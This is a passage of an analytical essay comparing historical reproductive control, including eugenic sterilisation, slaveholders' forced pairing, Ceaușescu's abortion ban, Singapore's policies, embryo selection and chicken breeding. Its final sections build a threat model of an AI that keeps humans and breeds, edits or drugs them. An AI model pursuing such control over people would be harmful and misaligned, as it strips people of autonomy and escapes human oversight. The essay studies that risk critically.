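| Sweden | 1935 to 1975 | about 63,000 | about 100 |

The totals aren't strictly comparable. Sweden's covers forty years and includes people who wanted the operation, especially towards the end, while Germany's covers little more than a decade and consists overwhelmingly of people who had no choice. From 1939 the Nazi state also murdered disabled people.

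In Britain the Eugenics Society campaigned for a law allowing voluntary sterilisation, but Parliament rejected its bill in July 1931 by 167 votes to 89. A government committee that included Fisher then recommended voluntary sterilisation, but it counted sterilisation as voluntary even when a parent or guardian consented for a patient who could not give reasonable consent.

### Punnett's arithmetic and Fisher's reply

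In 1917 the Cambridge geneticist Reginald Punnett, himself a supporter of eugenics, calculated how quickly a condition would disappear if one of these programmes stopped everyone who had it from having children. His published estimate embarrassed the movement. He assumed, as most geneticists then did, that feeble-mindedness was recessive, so that only people with two copies of a faulty gene had it and people with one copy were healthy carriers.

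Let q be the faulty version's share of all copies of the gene in the population. If people mate at random, the share of people with the condition is q². For a condition that affects 1 person in 100, q is 1/10, and 18 per cent of people carry the faulty version without knowing. Affected people hold only a fraction q of the faulty copies, which is a tenth for a condition that affects 1 person in 100 and a hundredth for one that affects 1 in 10,000. A programme that stops affected people from having children leaves the other copies untouched, so it becomes weaker as the condition becomes rarer.

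If none of the affected people reproduce, the children's generation has a frequency of q / (1 + q). Turn that upside down and the rule is very simple, because 1/q goes up by exactly one in each generation. So:

generations needed = 1/q(later) − 1/q(start)

To go from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, 1/q must rise from 10 to about 31.6, which takes 22 generations. To reach 1 in 10,000, it must rise to 100, which takes 90 generations in total. The formula matches Punnett's figures for successive tenfold cuts, which Aylward and McGuire (2025) report in *Defective data* as 22, 68 and 216 generations. Punnett put the feeble-minded at 3 in 1,000 in the United States and thought it would take about 8,000 years to reduce that to 1 in 100,000.

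Opponents of sterilisation quoted this with delight. Fisher replied in 1924, partly by looking at the other end of the same curve.

| Generations without births to affected people | Affected people per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 83 |
| 3 | 59 |
| 10 | 25 |
| 22 | 10 |
| 90 | 1 |

Sterilisation would cut the number of cases by 17.4 per cent in one generation and by over 40 per cent in three. Fisher saw no reason to dismiss such a reduction in suffering and public expense because eliminating the last few cases would take millennia. He also attacked Punnett's assumptions. He argued that feeble-minded people often had children with each other and that all the children of such couples would have the condition, so sterilisation would remove more cases than random mating implied. He added that no responsible authority believed every case came from the same gene.

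Fisher was right about the arithmetic. The Eugenics Archive's *Criticism of Eugenics* overstates the case when it says such calculations showed that sterilisation could never appreciably reduce the number of "mental defectives". Under Punnett's own model, sterilisation could do so for a while if the condition was common, but the model itself was weak. The Eugenics Society printed thousands of copies of Fisher's article and centred its 1930 campaign on the 17 per cent figure, until doctors who ran institutions objected. One of them, the psychiatrist Alfred Tredgold, estimated that only about 5 per cent of people certified as mentally deficient had a certified parent, so sterilising the parents could not have prevented more than about 5 per cent of cases.

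Tredgold's figure is also a test of the single-gene theory. If the condition were recessive and affected 1 person in 100, about 19 per cent of affected people should have at least one affected parent, nearly four times what he reported. Some of the gap may have come from parents no doctor had assessed, or from affected people already having few children. Still, the Society had no good answer. Its general secretary, C. P. Blacker, complained that Fisher now described the 17 per cent as an academic calculation and would not say what reduction was achievable in practice. The second edition of the Society's pamphlet left the number out.

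### Diagnosis, poverty and heredity

Selection works only if the breeder can identify the trait and the trait is substantially genetic. Eugenicists often managed neither.

"Feeble-minded" was the most common label and the vaguest. The American psychologist Henry Goddard gave intelligence tests to immigrants, some of whom spoke no English, and classified 83 per cent of the Jews and 79 per cent of the Italians as feeble-minded, according to the Eugenics Archive's *Flaws in Eugenics Research*. Most of these results were later withdrawn. Goddard was more cautious in *The Kallikak Family*, his study of one supposedly degenerate family, where he admitted that "we are still ignorant of the exact laws of inheritance" and that this made it hard to decide whom to sterilise. In a review called *Feeble-mindedness*, the editor of the *Journal of Heredity* conceded that the trait was probably complex,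 but considered this secondary to the danger to "the whole race".

Some of the sharpest criticism came from other eugenicists. In 1913 David Heron of the Galton Laboratory in London attacked the Eugenics Record Office, and especially its director Charles Davenport, for "fallacious methods of reasoning" (Legacies of Eugenics project, *Heron (1913) Mendelism and the Problem of Mental Defect*). Heron's colleague Karl Pearson argued that mental ability varied continuously, with no natural line between the defective and the normal. If Pearson was right, calculations like Punnett's and Fisher's, which sorted people into affected and unaffected, depended on where an official had chosen to draw the line.

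Pedigree charts also couldn't separate heredity from poverty. A family in which three generations are poor, ill-schooled and often in trouble with the police looks the same on a chart whether the cause is genes or circumstances. Davenport studied pellagra, a disease common among poor Southerners, and concluded that heredity played a large part in who got it. By then, the physician Joseph Goldberger had prevented it in orphanages and an asylum by feeding people better. *Promoting early 20th century American eugenics under the guise of science* (Lockhart and Satya-Murti, 2024) names Horace Mann Bond as an early sceptic. Bond pointed out that Black army recruits from some Northern states had scored higher on intelligence tests than white recruits from some Southern ones, which is easier to explain by schools than by race.

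The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who was not against eugenics in principle, thought only investigation could settle the influence of heredity on class differences. *Eugenics and the Genetics Society* (Aylward, Fairbanks and colleagues, 2026) quotes his complaint in 1924 that many eugenicists opposed help for poor children. He called it "a curious policy" to fight the evils of economic inequality by perpetuating it. Inequality is also a practical problem for anyone trying to breed people, because they can't tell which children have the genes they want while those children grow up in very unequal conditions.

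Schizophrenia provides something close to a direct test of whether such programmes worked. In 2010 Fuller Torrey and Robert Yolken estimated that the Nazi state had sterilised or killed at least 220,000 people with the illness, probably three-quarters or more of those living in Germany. Yet post-war studies found a high rate of new cases. That rate may not mean much, because there were few studies and doctors in different countries diagnosed schizophrenia differently, but there was no sign of the fall that the law's supporters had promised. Schizophrenia is strongly heritable, but many genes contribute to it and most people who develop it have no parent with it, so the programme missed most of the people who would pass those genes on.

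### Choosing among embryos

Modern selection is based on DNA rather than a diagnosis. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs outside the body, grow the embryos for a few days and transfer one to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. Clinics have long used this to avoid serious single-gene diseases. Companies have recently begun to offer polygenic scores, which add up the small estimated effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as height, risk of diabetes or intelligence.

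The gain from choosing the embryo with the highest score depends on how many embryos there are and how good the score is:

expected gain = i(n) × r × σ / √2

Here σ is the trait's standard deviation, r is the correlation between the score and the trait, and i(n) is how far the best of n random draws from a bell curve lies above the average, in standard deviations. The value of i(n) is 1.16 for five draws and 1.54 for ten. The formula divides by √2 because siblings differ from each other less than strangers do. The table gives the results in IQ points for scores that explain 5, 10 or 20 per cent of the variation (r²).

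| Embryos | Score explains 5% | Score explains 10% | Score explains 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 8.9 |

In 2019 the statistical geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 IQ points with the genetic scores then available. The *Guardian* reported that by 2024 one company, Heliospect, was telling prospective customers to expect more than six points from the best of ten embryos. By the formula, that gain would require a score that explains 13 or 14 per cent of the variation. Another company, Herasight, began openly offering intelligence scores in 2025. These estimated gains are averages, and they are somewhat optimistic. The embryo with the best score may not implant, and many couples have only two or three to choose from. Scores built mostly on people of European ancestry predict less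 well for everyone else. Some scores also predict differences between strangers better than differences between siblings, because they reflect the effects of growing up in a well-off home, which all of a couple's embryos would share.

Doubling the number of embryos from ten to twenty adds little, so improving the scores matters more than adding embryos. Even a good score would hardly change a population unless very many people used it. If one baby in a hundred gained five points, the national average would rise by 0.05 points.

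The results are far larger for single-gene diseases, and Punnett's arithmetic explains why. Children with the classic form of Tay-Sachs disease, a recessive disorder of the nervous system, die in early childhood. None has ever had children, so for centuries the effect was the same as if everyone with the disease had been sterilised, yet it persisted because healthy carriers passed the gene on. In the 1970s Jewish communities in North America, where carriers were relatively common, began to offer blood tests to find them. Couples who were both carriers could then test a pregnancy or, later, their embryos, and some people avoided marrying another carrier. Births of affected children in those communities fell by more than 90 per cent, although carriers continued to have children and the gene is still present.

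### Whether parental choice is eugenics

Bodmer and colleagues think parents' choices today are fundamentally different from the old programmes, because parents make them for their own sake and their children's, not for the benefit of society. Some defenders of parental selection still use the word "eugenics". In the 1990s the philosopher Nicholas Agar called it "liberal eugenics", meaning that the state should leave the choice to parents. Others use the word as a warning. Wilson (2019), in *Eugenics Undefended*, draws on his work with survivors of a sterilisation law that Alberta kept until 1972, and argues that eugenic thinking is still powerful. Aylward and colleagues, whose article grew out of the controversy over Bodmer's defence of Fisher, describe a contemporary revival of eugenics that they say geneticists have a duty to combat.

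Galton's definition of eugenics doesn't settle whether choosing between embryos counts. It covered all influences on inborn qualities, and he wanted most of them to be voluntary. But he was trying to improve a whole population, and a couple choosing between four embryos usually isn't.

Purpose is a hard test to apply when several people are involved. Aylward and McGuire describe a man they call Mr H, who was born with deformed hands and feet. His first five children did not have the condition, but the sixth did, and in late 1930 he wrote to the Eugenics Society asking for help to be sterilised. Blacker found a surgeon willing to operate privately, and members of the Society's council paid the bill. Mr H was thinking of his family, though he also approved of the Society's aims. Blacker wanted a sympathetic case to use in the campaign for a law. By the test Bodmer and colleagues propose, the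 operation was eugenics for Blacker but perhaps not for Mr H.

It seems more useful to ask who could have refused. Mr H could have changed his mind and had a seventh child, but Carrie Buck could not refuse sterilisation. Parents who choose an embryo are like Mr H in this respect, because no keeper decides for them. Unlike every sterilisation law, embryo selection also stops nobody from becoming a parent.

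Disabled critics reply that even if each couple chooses freely, their choices can together amount to a judgement about which people there should be fewer of. They have a point, particularly where parents hear a lot about a test and very little about life with the condition. Couples could also lose some of that freedom without any new law, for instance if insurers stopped covering the care of children whose parents had declined the test.

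## Cases that mix the two

Some slaveholders chose parents much as a cattle breeder would, and some governments that wanted more births still discouraged certain ones. Hawkins combined the two aims on a small scale when he demanded portly children from Rose Williams. If most keepers were like him, the distinction between breeding for numbers and breeding for traits would be of little use.

### Pairing the strong in the American South

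Djelid gathers many accounts of slaveholders who selected for traits. She covers 1808 to 1861 and relies mainly on the Works Progress Administration interviews, along with published memoirs and slaveholders' papers.

Louisa Everett told her interviewer that Jim McClain, who enslaved more than a hundred people in Virginia, forced men and women together even if they already had families, and looked for pairs likely to produce strong children. He threatened Everett and a man named Sam with a whip until they accepted each other. Because she and Sam were healthy and had big babies, he never made her take another man. Charlotte Martin's enslaver in Florida found raising people for sale very profitable, and set aside the strongest men and women purely for breeding. In Alabama, Sarah Porter's enslaver refused to let her marry Andy White because he thought light-skinned men were weaker than dark ones.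 The couple ran away, married and had eleven children.

Owners also made deals with each other for enslaved men to father children. Some hired out men they called "stockmen". In a damaged 1817 letter from Bourbon County, Kentucky, a writer who signed only with initials mentioned an offer of $750 and a wish to see "your man Charles and my woman brought together".

Other owners in the study wanted enslaved children and weren't choosy about their traits. Edward Covey, a poor farmer whom Frederick Douglass described in his memoirs, could afford only one enslaved woman, Caroline. He hired a man and locked the two up together every night, and by the end of the year she had twins. A young Mississippi settler named George could afford to buy a man, Martin, but not a woman as well. His uncle bought a woman called Marylin and lent her to him. The uncle would own her first child, George would own the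 second, and they would continue to alternate. George liked that Marylin was big and strong, but the bargain was about numbers, and neither man reserved the right to pick the sturdier children.

Djelid finds little evidence of the "breeding farms" that abolitionists said existed to produce children for sale. In this she agrees with Fogel and Engerman, who dismissed the whole subject as an abolitionist story, but she thinks they defined forced reproduction too narrowly. On her account, owners mostly matched people unsystematically, one couple at a time, using methods that ranged from whipping to granting or refusing permission to marry. Many matches began when a man asked his owner for a particular woman, whose own wishes were often ignored.

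Unsystematic matching can raise the number of births, but it is a poor way to change a population's traits. If an owner picked an unusually strong father for one birth in twenty, the breeder's equation predicts that the next generation's average would move by only a twentieth of the gain in that one child. He would probably then sell the child, which would remove even that gain from the group he owned. McClain could not have created a stronger breed of people this way, whatever he intended.

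### How far to trust the interviews

The interviews have well-known faults. More than seventy years had passed since emancipation, and most of the people interviewed had been slaves only as children. The Library of Congress's *The Limitations of the Slave Narrative Collection* adds that most of the interviewers were white amateurs, and that a few came from families that had owned the person they were questioning. The historian Paul Escott found that 72 per cent of the people who spoke to white interviewers said their food had been good, compared with 46 per cent of those who spoke to Black interviewers. The shares who were unfavourable about their former masters were 26 and 39 per cent respectively.

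That bias probably hides forced pairing more than it exaggerates it, since someone softening the story for a white visitor would likely leave it out. But many of the stories are about parents or grandparents, and became exaggerated as they were retold. The claim that one man, Luke Blackshear, fathered 56 children came from a grandchild. The project interviewed fewer than 2 per cent of surviving former slaves, and nobody knows how it chose them, so no one can work out from the collection how common forced pairing was.

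Slaveholders' own records hardly mention it. Djelid suggests that owners wanted to hide it from abolitionists or thought it too ordinary to write down, or that the papers have been lost. These explanations are all plausible, but the records would look much the same if few owners had done it.

The wording of the interviews also needs to be read with care. An unnamed witness said that enslavers in Kentucky allowed only strong, healthy women to have children and bred them to a man with a strong physique, just as people managed horses, cattle and dogs "today in order to improve the stock". By the 1930s Americans had been hearing about eugenics for a generation, and some of the project's writers and editors revised the witnesses' accounts. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what owners did than of any theory they held.

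Djelid concludes that owners cared about both the "quality" and the quantity of the people they held. An owner such as Martin's enslaver ranked the people he held, but unlike a eugenicist, he did not want their number to shrink, because he owned them.

### Why a keeper who wants numbers might still select

The Kentucky witness said the master chose the father to get "a good price for his progeny". Buyers paid more for strong workers. An economic model of ordinary families helps to show how far this price difference would lead an owner to select for strength.

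Economists had long noticed that parents with more children tend to spend less on each. Becker and Lewis (1974), in *Interaction between Quantity and Quality of Children*, explained this without assuming anything unusual about what parents want. "Quality" here means roughly what parents put into each child, such as schooling and health care, and not the child's worth. If n is the number of children, q the quality of each and π the price of a unit of quality, then:

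spending on children = n × q × π

cost of one more child = q × π

cost of one more unit of quality for every child = n × π

The more parents spend on each child, the more another child costs. A couple who spend $10,000 a year on each of their three children would need another $10,000 for a fourth. If they spend $20,000 on each, a fourth costs $20,000. Having more children also makes it more expensive to increase spending on each one. An extra $1,000 per child costs $3,000 with three children and $5,000 with five. Becker and Lewis used this to explain how richer parents can end up with fewer children even if they don't want fewer. Richer parents spend more on each child, which raises the cost of having another.

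Real families do not always behave as the model predicts. *Rationed Fertility*, a later paper on the theory, cites two well-known studies, by Black, Devereux and Salvanes and by Angrist, Lavy and Schlosser, which found that an extra child had little or no effect on how the others turned out. Parents can work longer hours or give up other things instead of spending less on each child. But for anyone who pays for children, including a slaveholder, having more of them on a fixed budget leaves less to spend on each.

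Suppose a slaveholder has $6,000 for rearing children. He can raise twelve at $500 each and sell them for $600 each, which brings in $7,200. Or he can raise ten and feed them better, at $600 each. Ten children bring in more than twelve only if each sells for over $720, so below that price he prefers the larger number. He wants money in both cases, but when he raises ten he looks like a man who cares about quality.

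Choosing a father is cheaper than feeding children better, because the cost does not rise with every child. Becker and Lewis allowed for costs that depend on children's quality but not on their number, and gave handed-down clothes as a possible example. If a slaveholder pays $50 to hire a strong man as the father, and expects each resulting child to sell for $20 more, he loses $30 on a single child but gains $150 on ten. In such a case, the more children an owner wants, the more reason he has to be particular about the father.

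Stopping weaker people from having children is a different matter. In the earlier example, a surviving child cost $547 to rear. If a twelve-year-old usually sells for $600, and buyers pay 10% less for a weak one, the owner loses $7 on the weak child and would rather it were never born. If the usual price is $1,000, the weak child sells for $900 and he makes $353. So a slaveholder interested only in money might keep some women from having children when prices were low, but want children from everyone when prices were high. The Kentucky owners may have been doing this. They may also have thought that a strong woman's babies would take up all the food and nursing they were willing to pay for.

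### Birth campaigns in Italy and Romania

Benito Mussolini wanted to increase Italy's population. In May 1927 he asked what 40 million Italians were against 90 million Germans and 200 million Slavs, and set a target of 60 million by the middle of the century. He taxed bachelors, gave tax relief and prizes to large families, and introduced a penal code that listed abortion and the promotion of contraception among crimes against the "stock". But Italy's birth rate fell from about 27 per thousand people in 1927 to about 23 in the late 1930s, and in 1950 the population was around 47 million.

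Mussolini wanted more children from all the people he counted as Italian. Italian population experts talked a great deal about improving the race, but his regime never passed a sterilisation law, which the Catholic Church would have fought. It did forbid some unions. A 1937 decree punished Italians who lived as couples with African subjects in the colonies, and the racial laws of 1938 banned marriages between "Aryan" Italians and Jews or others the law classed as non-Aryan.

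Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist leader of Romania, used much more force. Before 1966 abortion was legal and the main method of birth control, with about 1.1 million operations a year. In October 1966 he banned it for most women by Decree 770. *The remarkable story of Romanian women's struggle to manage their fertility*, by Horga, Gerdts and Potts, lists the exceptions: women over 45, women who already had four children, pregnancies that followed rape or incest or threatened the woman's life, and cases of congenital defect. The government also put police in hospitals, made women undergo gynaecological examinations, and taxed couples still childless after two years of marriage unless a doctor certified they were infertile.

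Births rose from 273,687 in 1966 to 527,764 in 1967, according to Country Studies' *Demographic Policy*. The fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates, rose from 1.9 to 3.6. Women then found illegal ways round the ban, and the rate fell to 2.9 in 1970 and 2.2 in the early 1980s. Dumanescu and Bolovan (2022) conclude that by the end of communism fertility was very close to its level before the decree. The ban was probably still having some effect, since the rate dropped from 2.2 in 1989 to 1.8 in 1990, once abortion was legal again, though the economy was also collapsing.

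Maternal deaths nearly doubled, from 85 per 100,000 live births in 1965 to 169 in 1989, and unsafe abortion caused 147 of the 169. Within a year after abortion was legalised, the rate fell to 84.

*Abortion Ban and the Next Generation's Family Formation Decisions* (Köksal, Balbo and Billari, 2026) identifies the supply of workers as Ceaușescu's main motive. That makes the decree a case of breeding for numbers, and a purer one than most breeding by slaveholders, since officials paid little attention to who the parents were. The exception for congenital defects was slightly selective, but it allowed abortion without requiring it. The exception for mothers of four resembles the Jamaican law that rewarded women with six living children, in that the state demanded less of a woman once she had supplied enough children.

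Ceaușescu's decree changed the mix of parents by accident. Educated women in the cities had used abortion most, so at first the decree affected them most. Later they could get contraceptives or an illegal abortion more easily than poorer women could. Ceaușescu also forced up the number of children without paying for them. Much as Becker and Lewis would have expected, schools became crowded, the children did worse in education and at work, and parents gave up perhaps 150,000 to 200,000 of them to grim state institutions.

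### Singapore's change of aim

Singapore tried to lower the number of births, then to change who had them, and finally to raise the number again, within about twenty years and under the same ruling party. In 1972 it began charging higher hospital fees for each additional birth and stopped paid maternity leave after the third child. *Population Position Paper 1988* (1988), by the Singaporean women's organisation AWARE, reports that the government tightened these rules in 1973 and gave fourth and later children lower priority for primary school places. By 1975 fertility had fallen to replacement level.

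The prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, then began to worry about which women were having the children. He opened his National Day speech of August 1983, *Talent for the Future* (Lee 1983), with the year's growth figures, then warned that future growth was under threat because graduate women were marrying late or not at all, and having few babies. In 1984 the government brought in what people called the graduate mothers scheme. openDemocracy's *Regulating sexual citizenship in Singapore* describes tax breaks for graduate women and priority for their children at some of the best schools. The government encouraged women without degrees to stop at two children and offered them S$10,000 to be sterilised.

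This was both positive and negative eugenics, though it worked through payments and school places. Lee also treated a degree as a sign of inherited ability, which was doubtful, since many Singaporean women of that generation had left school early because their families were poor.

*Parliamentary General Election 1984* reports that many people blamed the scheme for the ruling party's loss of more than ten percentage points in that year's vote. The government withdrew the school priority in 1985. Fertility fell below 1.5 in 1986, and the new slogan for couples was "Have three or more, if you can afford it", according to the Singapore Women's Hall of Fame's *Our Perplexing Population Problem*. The last five words kept a little of the old preference for well-off parents. By 1991 Lee's successor, Goh Chok Tong, was speaking plainly about numbers, and a later article on marriage and the family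 in Singapore, *We Need 50,000 Babies a Year*, takes its title from his announcement.

Lee himself evidently came to see immigrants as a partial economic substitute for births, though he was not happy about the number of either. *How to Get People to Make More Babies in Singapore* (Global Issues, 2012) reports that in 2012, with fertility at 1.2, he warned that the country had to choose between more babies and more immigrants to stay prosperous.

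### Broiler chickens

Broilers, the chickens raised for meat, are the clearest case of breeding for both numbers and traits. Researchers at the University of Alberta kept two old strains unselected, one from 1957 and one from 1978, and raised them alongside a 2005 commercial strain. At eight weeks the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms. All three strains had the same feed and conditions, so most of the difference came from breeding. The number of broilers also grew enormously, and people now slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year, most of them broilers.

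The broiler industry avoids a conflict between breeding for traits and breeding for numbers by using different birds for each. A handful of companies select among a small number of pedigree birds, whose descendants go through several rounds of multiplication before they reach a farm. If a pedigree hen has fifty breeding daughters, each of them has fifty more, and each of those granddaughters has 140 chicks for meat, the pedigree hen has 350,000 broiler descendants. This spreads the cost of choosing one good bird over hundreds of thousands of others, as a slaveholder did on a far smaller scale with a hired father. The broilers themselves never breed. Farmers slaughter them at about six weeks, and the number hatched depends only on how many the market will take.

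Even in broiler chickens, growth and reproduction conflict. Modern broilers have such large appetites that they get too fat to breed well if they eat freely, so farmers restrict the parent flocks' feed, which often leaves the birds hungry.

Slaveholders could not have achieved a change close to this. The 1957 and 2005 chicken strains were roughly fifty generations apart, while only about two human generations passed between 1808 and 1861. Chicken breeders also control every mating and can discard all but the best few birds, whereas a slaveholder who discarded most of the people he held would have ruined himself financially.

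### Telling the aims apart

The basic test is still whether a keeper would welcome any extra birth, but costs complicate the answer, as the weak child in the example shows. It therefore helps to ask whether the keeper would want the child if someone else paid for its upkeep. A slaveholder would gladly take the child. Many eugenicists complained about the expense of institutions, but removing that expense would not have satisfied them, because the child would still grow up and pass on its supposed defect.

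It also matters whether the keeper prevents births as well as promoting them. Slaveholders who interfered with courtship mostly stopped particular couples from forming. Benjamin Russell remembered a mistress in South Carolina who told a young woman that if she couldn't pick a better mate, "I'll do the picking for you." The mistress objected to the man but still expected children, whereas Virginia officials wanted Carrie Buck to have no children by anyone.

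Asking what the keeper would accept instead of the births may reveal the most about its aim. An owner who followed the rear-or-buy rule would accept a worker bought at market. A keeper that wants a trait might accept another way to get it, such as schooling instead of selection, or might be content with fewer people.

| Keeper | Is any extra birth welcome? | Does it try to prevent births? | What would it accept instead? |
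|---|---|---|---|
| American slaveholders, 1808 to 1861 | Usually, if the child would repay its cost | Seldom, though some vetoed couples | Workers they could buy |
| Virginia's sterilisation officials | No | Yes, by surgery | Confining people through their fertile years |
| Mussolini | Only if he counted the child as Italian | Only by banning mixed unions | Very little, since foreigners would not do |
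| Ceaușescu | Almost always | No | Other workers, in principle |
| Singapore in 1984 | No | Yes, by payment | Talented immigrants |
| Chicken companies, pedigree birds | No | Yes, by discarding most birds | Another source of the same genes |
| Chicken farmers, broilers | Yes, up to what the market will take | No | Another animal that was as profitable |

A case can fit breeding for numbers by some of these measures and breeding for traits by others. Mussolini's campaign looks like breeding for numbers by most of them, yet he would not have taken immigrants, because he wanted more of one particular people. He restricted the population by ancestry, but within it he wanted only greater numbers. Slaveholders similarly wanted any number of children, provided that the law made them slaves. A keeper can therefore be strict about which population it enlarges without trying to change that population's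 inherited traits.

### Dorothy Roberts's challenge

The legal scholar Dorothy Roberts would object to drawing this line too firmly. In *Killing the Black Body* (1997), she treats slaveholders' property claims on unborn children and the coerced sterilisation of Black women in the twentieth century as parts of one long assault on Black women's right to decide about childbearing. In a podcast interview published by the African American Policy Forum (*Transcript from IMKC "What Slavery Engendered"*, 2019), she said that Black women are no longer forced to have children, as they were under slavery, and are more likely to be coerced into not having them. She sees both as resting on the belief that someone other than Black women themselves must control their childbearing.

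She also argues that slavery laid a foundation for eugenics by making it seem natural for governments to regulate some people's reproduction for the good of others. In her view, it also left behind an image of Black women as dangerous or irresponsible mothers, which later helped to justify sterilising women on welfare. On this account, sorting keepers by what they wanted draws attention to their purposes and away from the women.

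Roberts is surely right about what the two practices have in common. *Reproductive Justice and Transformative Constitutionalism*, a law review article, defines reproductive oppression as using a person's reproductive capacity "to serve the goals of others", and says that its form changes. That definition covers Williams, Buck and the women of Romania. The movement for reproductive justice, which a group of Black women in Chicago named in 1994, therefore claims both a right to have children, which would have helped Buck, and a right not to, which would have helped Williams.

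Her historical claim is harder to apply to every case. Racism and the memory of slavery do not explain why Virginia sterilised Buck, who was white, or why Sweden sterilised so many Swedes. Eugenicists also had contempt for poor and disabled people of their own race.

The distinction between numbers and traits explains why Black women were forced to have children in one period and prevented from having them in another. The North Carolina planters of 1737 pressed enslaved women to have babies. Child Trends' *Promoting Black Girls' and Women's Sexual and Reproductive Health* reports that from 1950 to 1966 the same state sterilised Black women at more than three times the rate of white women. Roberts can explain why both the planters and the later officials felt entitled to decide whether Black women had children, but the belief she describes could lead to either policy. The policy changed because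 a Black child had been an asset to the planter who owned the child, while the officials of the 1950s saw a poor Black child as a burden on taxpayers who would probably inherit the mother's supposed unfitness.

Her argument is also a reason not to mistake a keeper's lack of interest in births for freedom. Jamaican planters who could still buy replacements put little pressure on enslaved women to have children, but worked them so hard that many could not have raised a child even if they had wanted one.

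## Whether a keeper's aims predict how it controls reproduction

Jamaican planters gave mothers of large families lighter work when they feared losing their supply of Africans, and tried to take it back once newborn children were free. How they treated births followed what a birth was worth to them. If other keepers behave the same way, then anyone who knew what an AI valued in the humans it kept could predict how it would control their reproduction. The argument has three premises:

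1. A keeper controls births in the way that serves what it values in the people it keeps.
2. A keeper that values output which almost anyone could supply will want more people, and a keeper that values a characteristic will select for it.
3. An AI that kept humans would value their labour, some property of theirs, or neither.

It follows that an AI that valued labour would breed humans for numbers, an AI that valued a particular trait would breed them for that trait, and an AI that valued neither would have no reason to do either. This is not evidence about how likely an AI is to keep humans at all. All three premises are roughly right, but each needs qualification.

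### Keepers who acted against their interests

Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, stated the first premise brutally in a speech at Posen in October 1943. He told his officers that he cared whether other peoples prospered or starved only so far as Germany needed them as slaves. Germany did need them. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor* reports that German military campaigns had created a huge shortage of workers, which the authorities filled by conscripting foreigners. Yet many of these workers died of ill-treatment, disease and starvation. *Forced Labour*, an Australian educational page, states that the Nazis also murdered some concentration camp prisoners for ideological reasons despite needing their labour.

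Gerlach (2016) argues that ideology and economic interest were entangled, which makes blanket statements that ideology overrode economic interest untenable. For example, officials at first sent pregnant Polish and Soviet workers home. From 1943 they pressed many of these women to have abortions and took babies away from others, often putting the babies in homes where large numbers died of neglect. Racists had an obvious reason for this policy, but so did officials who followed the rear-or-buy rule, because a baby born in 1943 could do no useful work until the mid-1950s, while the army could seize a grown worker immediately.

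Sexual exploitation is harder to fit into the argument. A slaveholder who raped a woman he owned might gain another slave if she had a child, but that was probably seldom his reason. Census takers in 1860 recorded about a tenth of enslaved Americans as "mulatto", their word for people of mixed ancestry. Many of them were descended from a white man who was not trying to breed for numbers or for traits.

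Other keepers had clear aims but pursued them badly. Eugenicists relied on worthless diagnoses, and planters who needed enslaved women to have children still overworked them during pregnancy.

The premise is probably true if it means that a keeper serves everything it values, including sex and racial pride, by whatever means it thinks will work. But this version is nearly empty, because one can explain almost any behaviour afterwards by adding another motive. It predicts something only if we can find out what a keeper values without looking at how it treats births. Historians can use slaveholders' letters and the prices they paid. An AI's developers would know what they had trained it to do, but that might not be what it ended up wanting. An AI would probably make fewer scientific mistakes than Laughlin did, however, and it would have no sexual interest in anyone. Its treatment of births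 might therefore follow its aims more closely than any slaveholder's did, even though those aims would be harder to discover.

### Getting the same thing without breeding

A slaveholder who wanted another worker had to buy or raise a human being, but an AI might build a robot or copy a program instead. If it wanted people to have a certain trait, it might teach them, drug them, or edit their genes.

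Selective breeding makes sense only for traits that vary between people and that children inherit from their parents. Language is learned, so a keeper that loved the sound of spoken Welsh would do better to hire teachers than to choose parents. If everyone already has a trait, a keeper that wants more of it has a reason to want more people, so valuing a trait can lead to breeding for numbers.

Breeding is also slow. Suppose an AI wanted to raise some trait by three standard deviations, so that the average person would match roughly the top 1 in 700 today, and allowed only the top tenth of each generation to have children. Those parents would average about 1.75 standard deviations above the population, so with a heritability of 0.4 the breeder's equation predicts a gain of 0.7 standard deviations per generation. At 25 years to a generation, the change would take more than a century. Each couple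 would also have to raise about twenty children to keep the population from shrinking.

*Are we the Wolves now?*, a short forum post, describes a hypothetical AI that breeds people to be compliant, calm or good at particular tasks. It is speculative and offers little argument, but it makes the sensible point that gene editing and artificial wombs could let an AI skip generations of selective breeding.

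Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also think that an AI that liked having humans around would probably want to change some things about them, and they doubt that the results would be pretty. *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI that wanted to preserve humans with people who want to preserve nature. Even conservationists might remove parasites that cause agony and mosquitoes that kill children, if they could.

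The second premise therefore holds for what a keeper tries to increase, but not for the method. An AI that valued output would want more of whatever supplied it, which might not be people. An AI that valued a trait would want to make it more common, presumably by whatever method took the fewest resources. Editing embryos would still be breeding for traits, because the AI would be controlling which inherited characteristics people were born with. If it retrained or drugged adults instead, it could leave their reproduction alone.

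### Several aims, or several AIs

The third premise covers every case because an AI either values something about humans or doesn't, but a keeper can have several aims at once. Bildung NS-Zwangsarbeit's *Groups of Forced Labourers* describes how Nazi ideology classed people as useful or useless and as superior or inferior. The regime expected women it classed as Aryan to have as many children as possible, but it sterilised other Germans and forced foreign workers to have abortions.

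Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI's aims would distort one another. They imagine an AI with millions of preferences, including a slight one for "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s forever, or let those values change but steer them towards its own odd tastes. They offer these as illustrations and don't expect an AI to get even that far.

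Births would quickly bring a keeper's aims into conflict. Suppose an AI respected people's choices but also wanted to prevent suffering, and a couple chose to have a child who would inherit a painful disease. Someone who knew both aims could predict what the AI would do only if they also knew which aim it put first.

A slaveholder in Virginia raised enslaved children partly because planters in Mississippi would buy them, so his conduct depended on what other keepers wanted. Similarly, if there were many AIs with different aims, they might trade humans, divide them up, or stop each other from mistreating them. An AI that devoted many resources to its humans might also be outcompeted by rivals that devoted none. In any of these cases, the aims of a single AI would be a poor guide to what happened.

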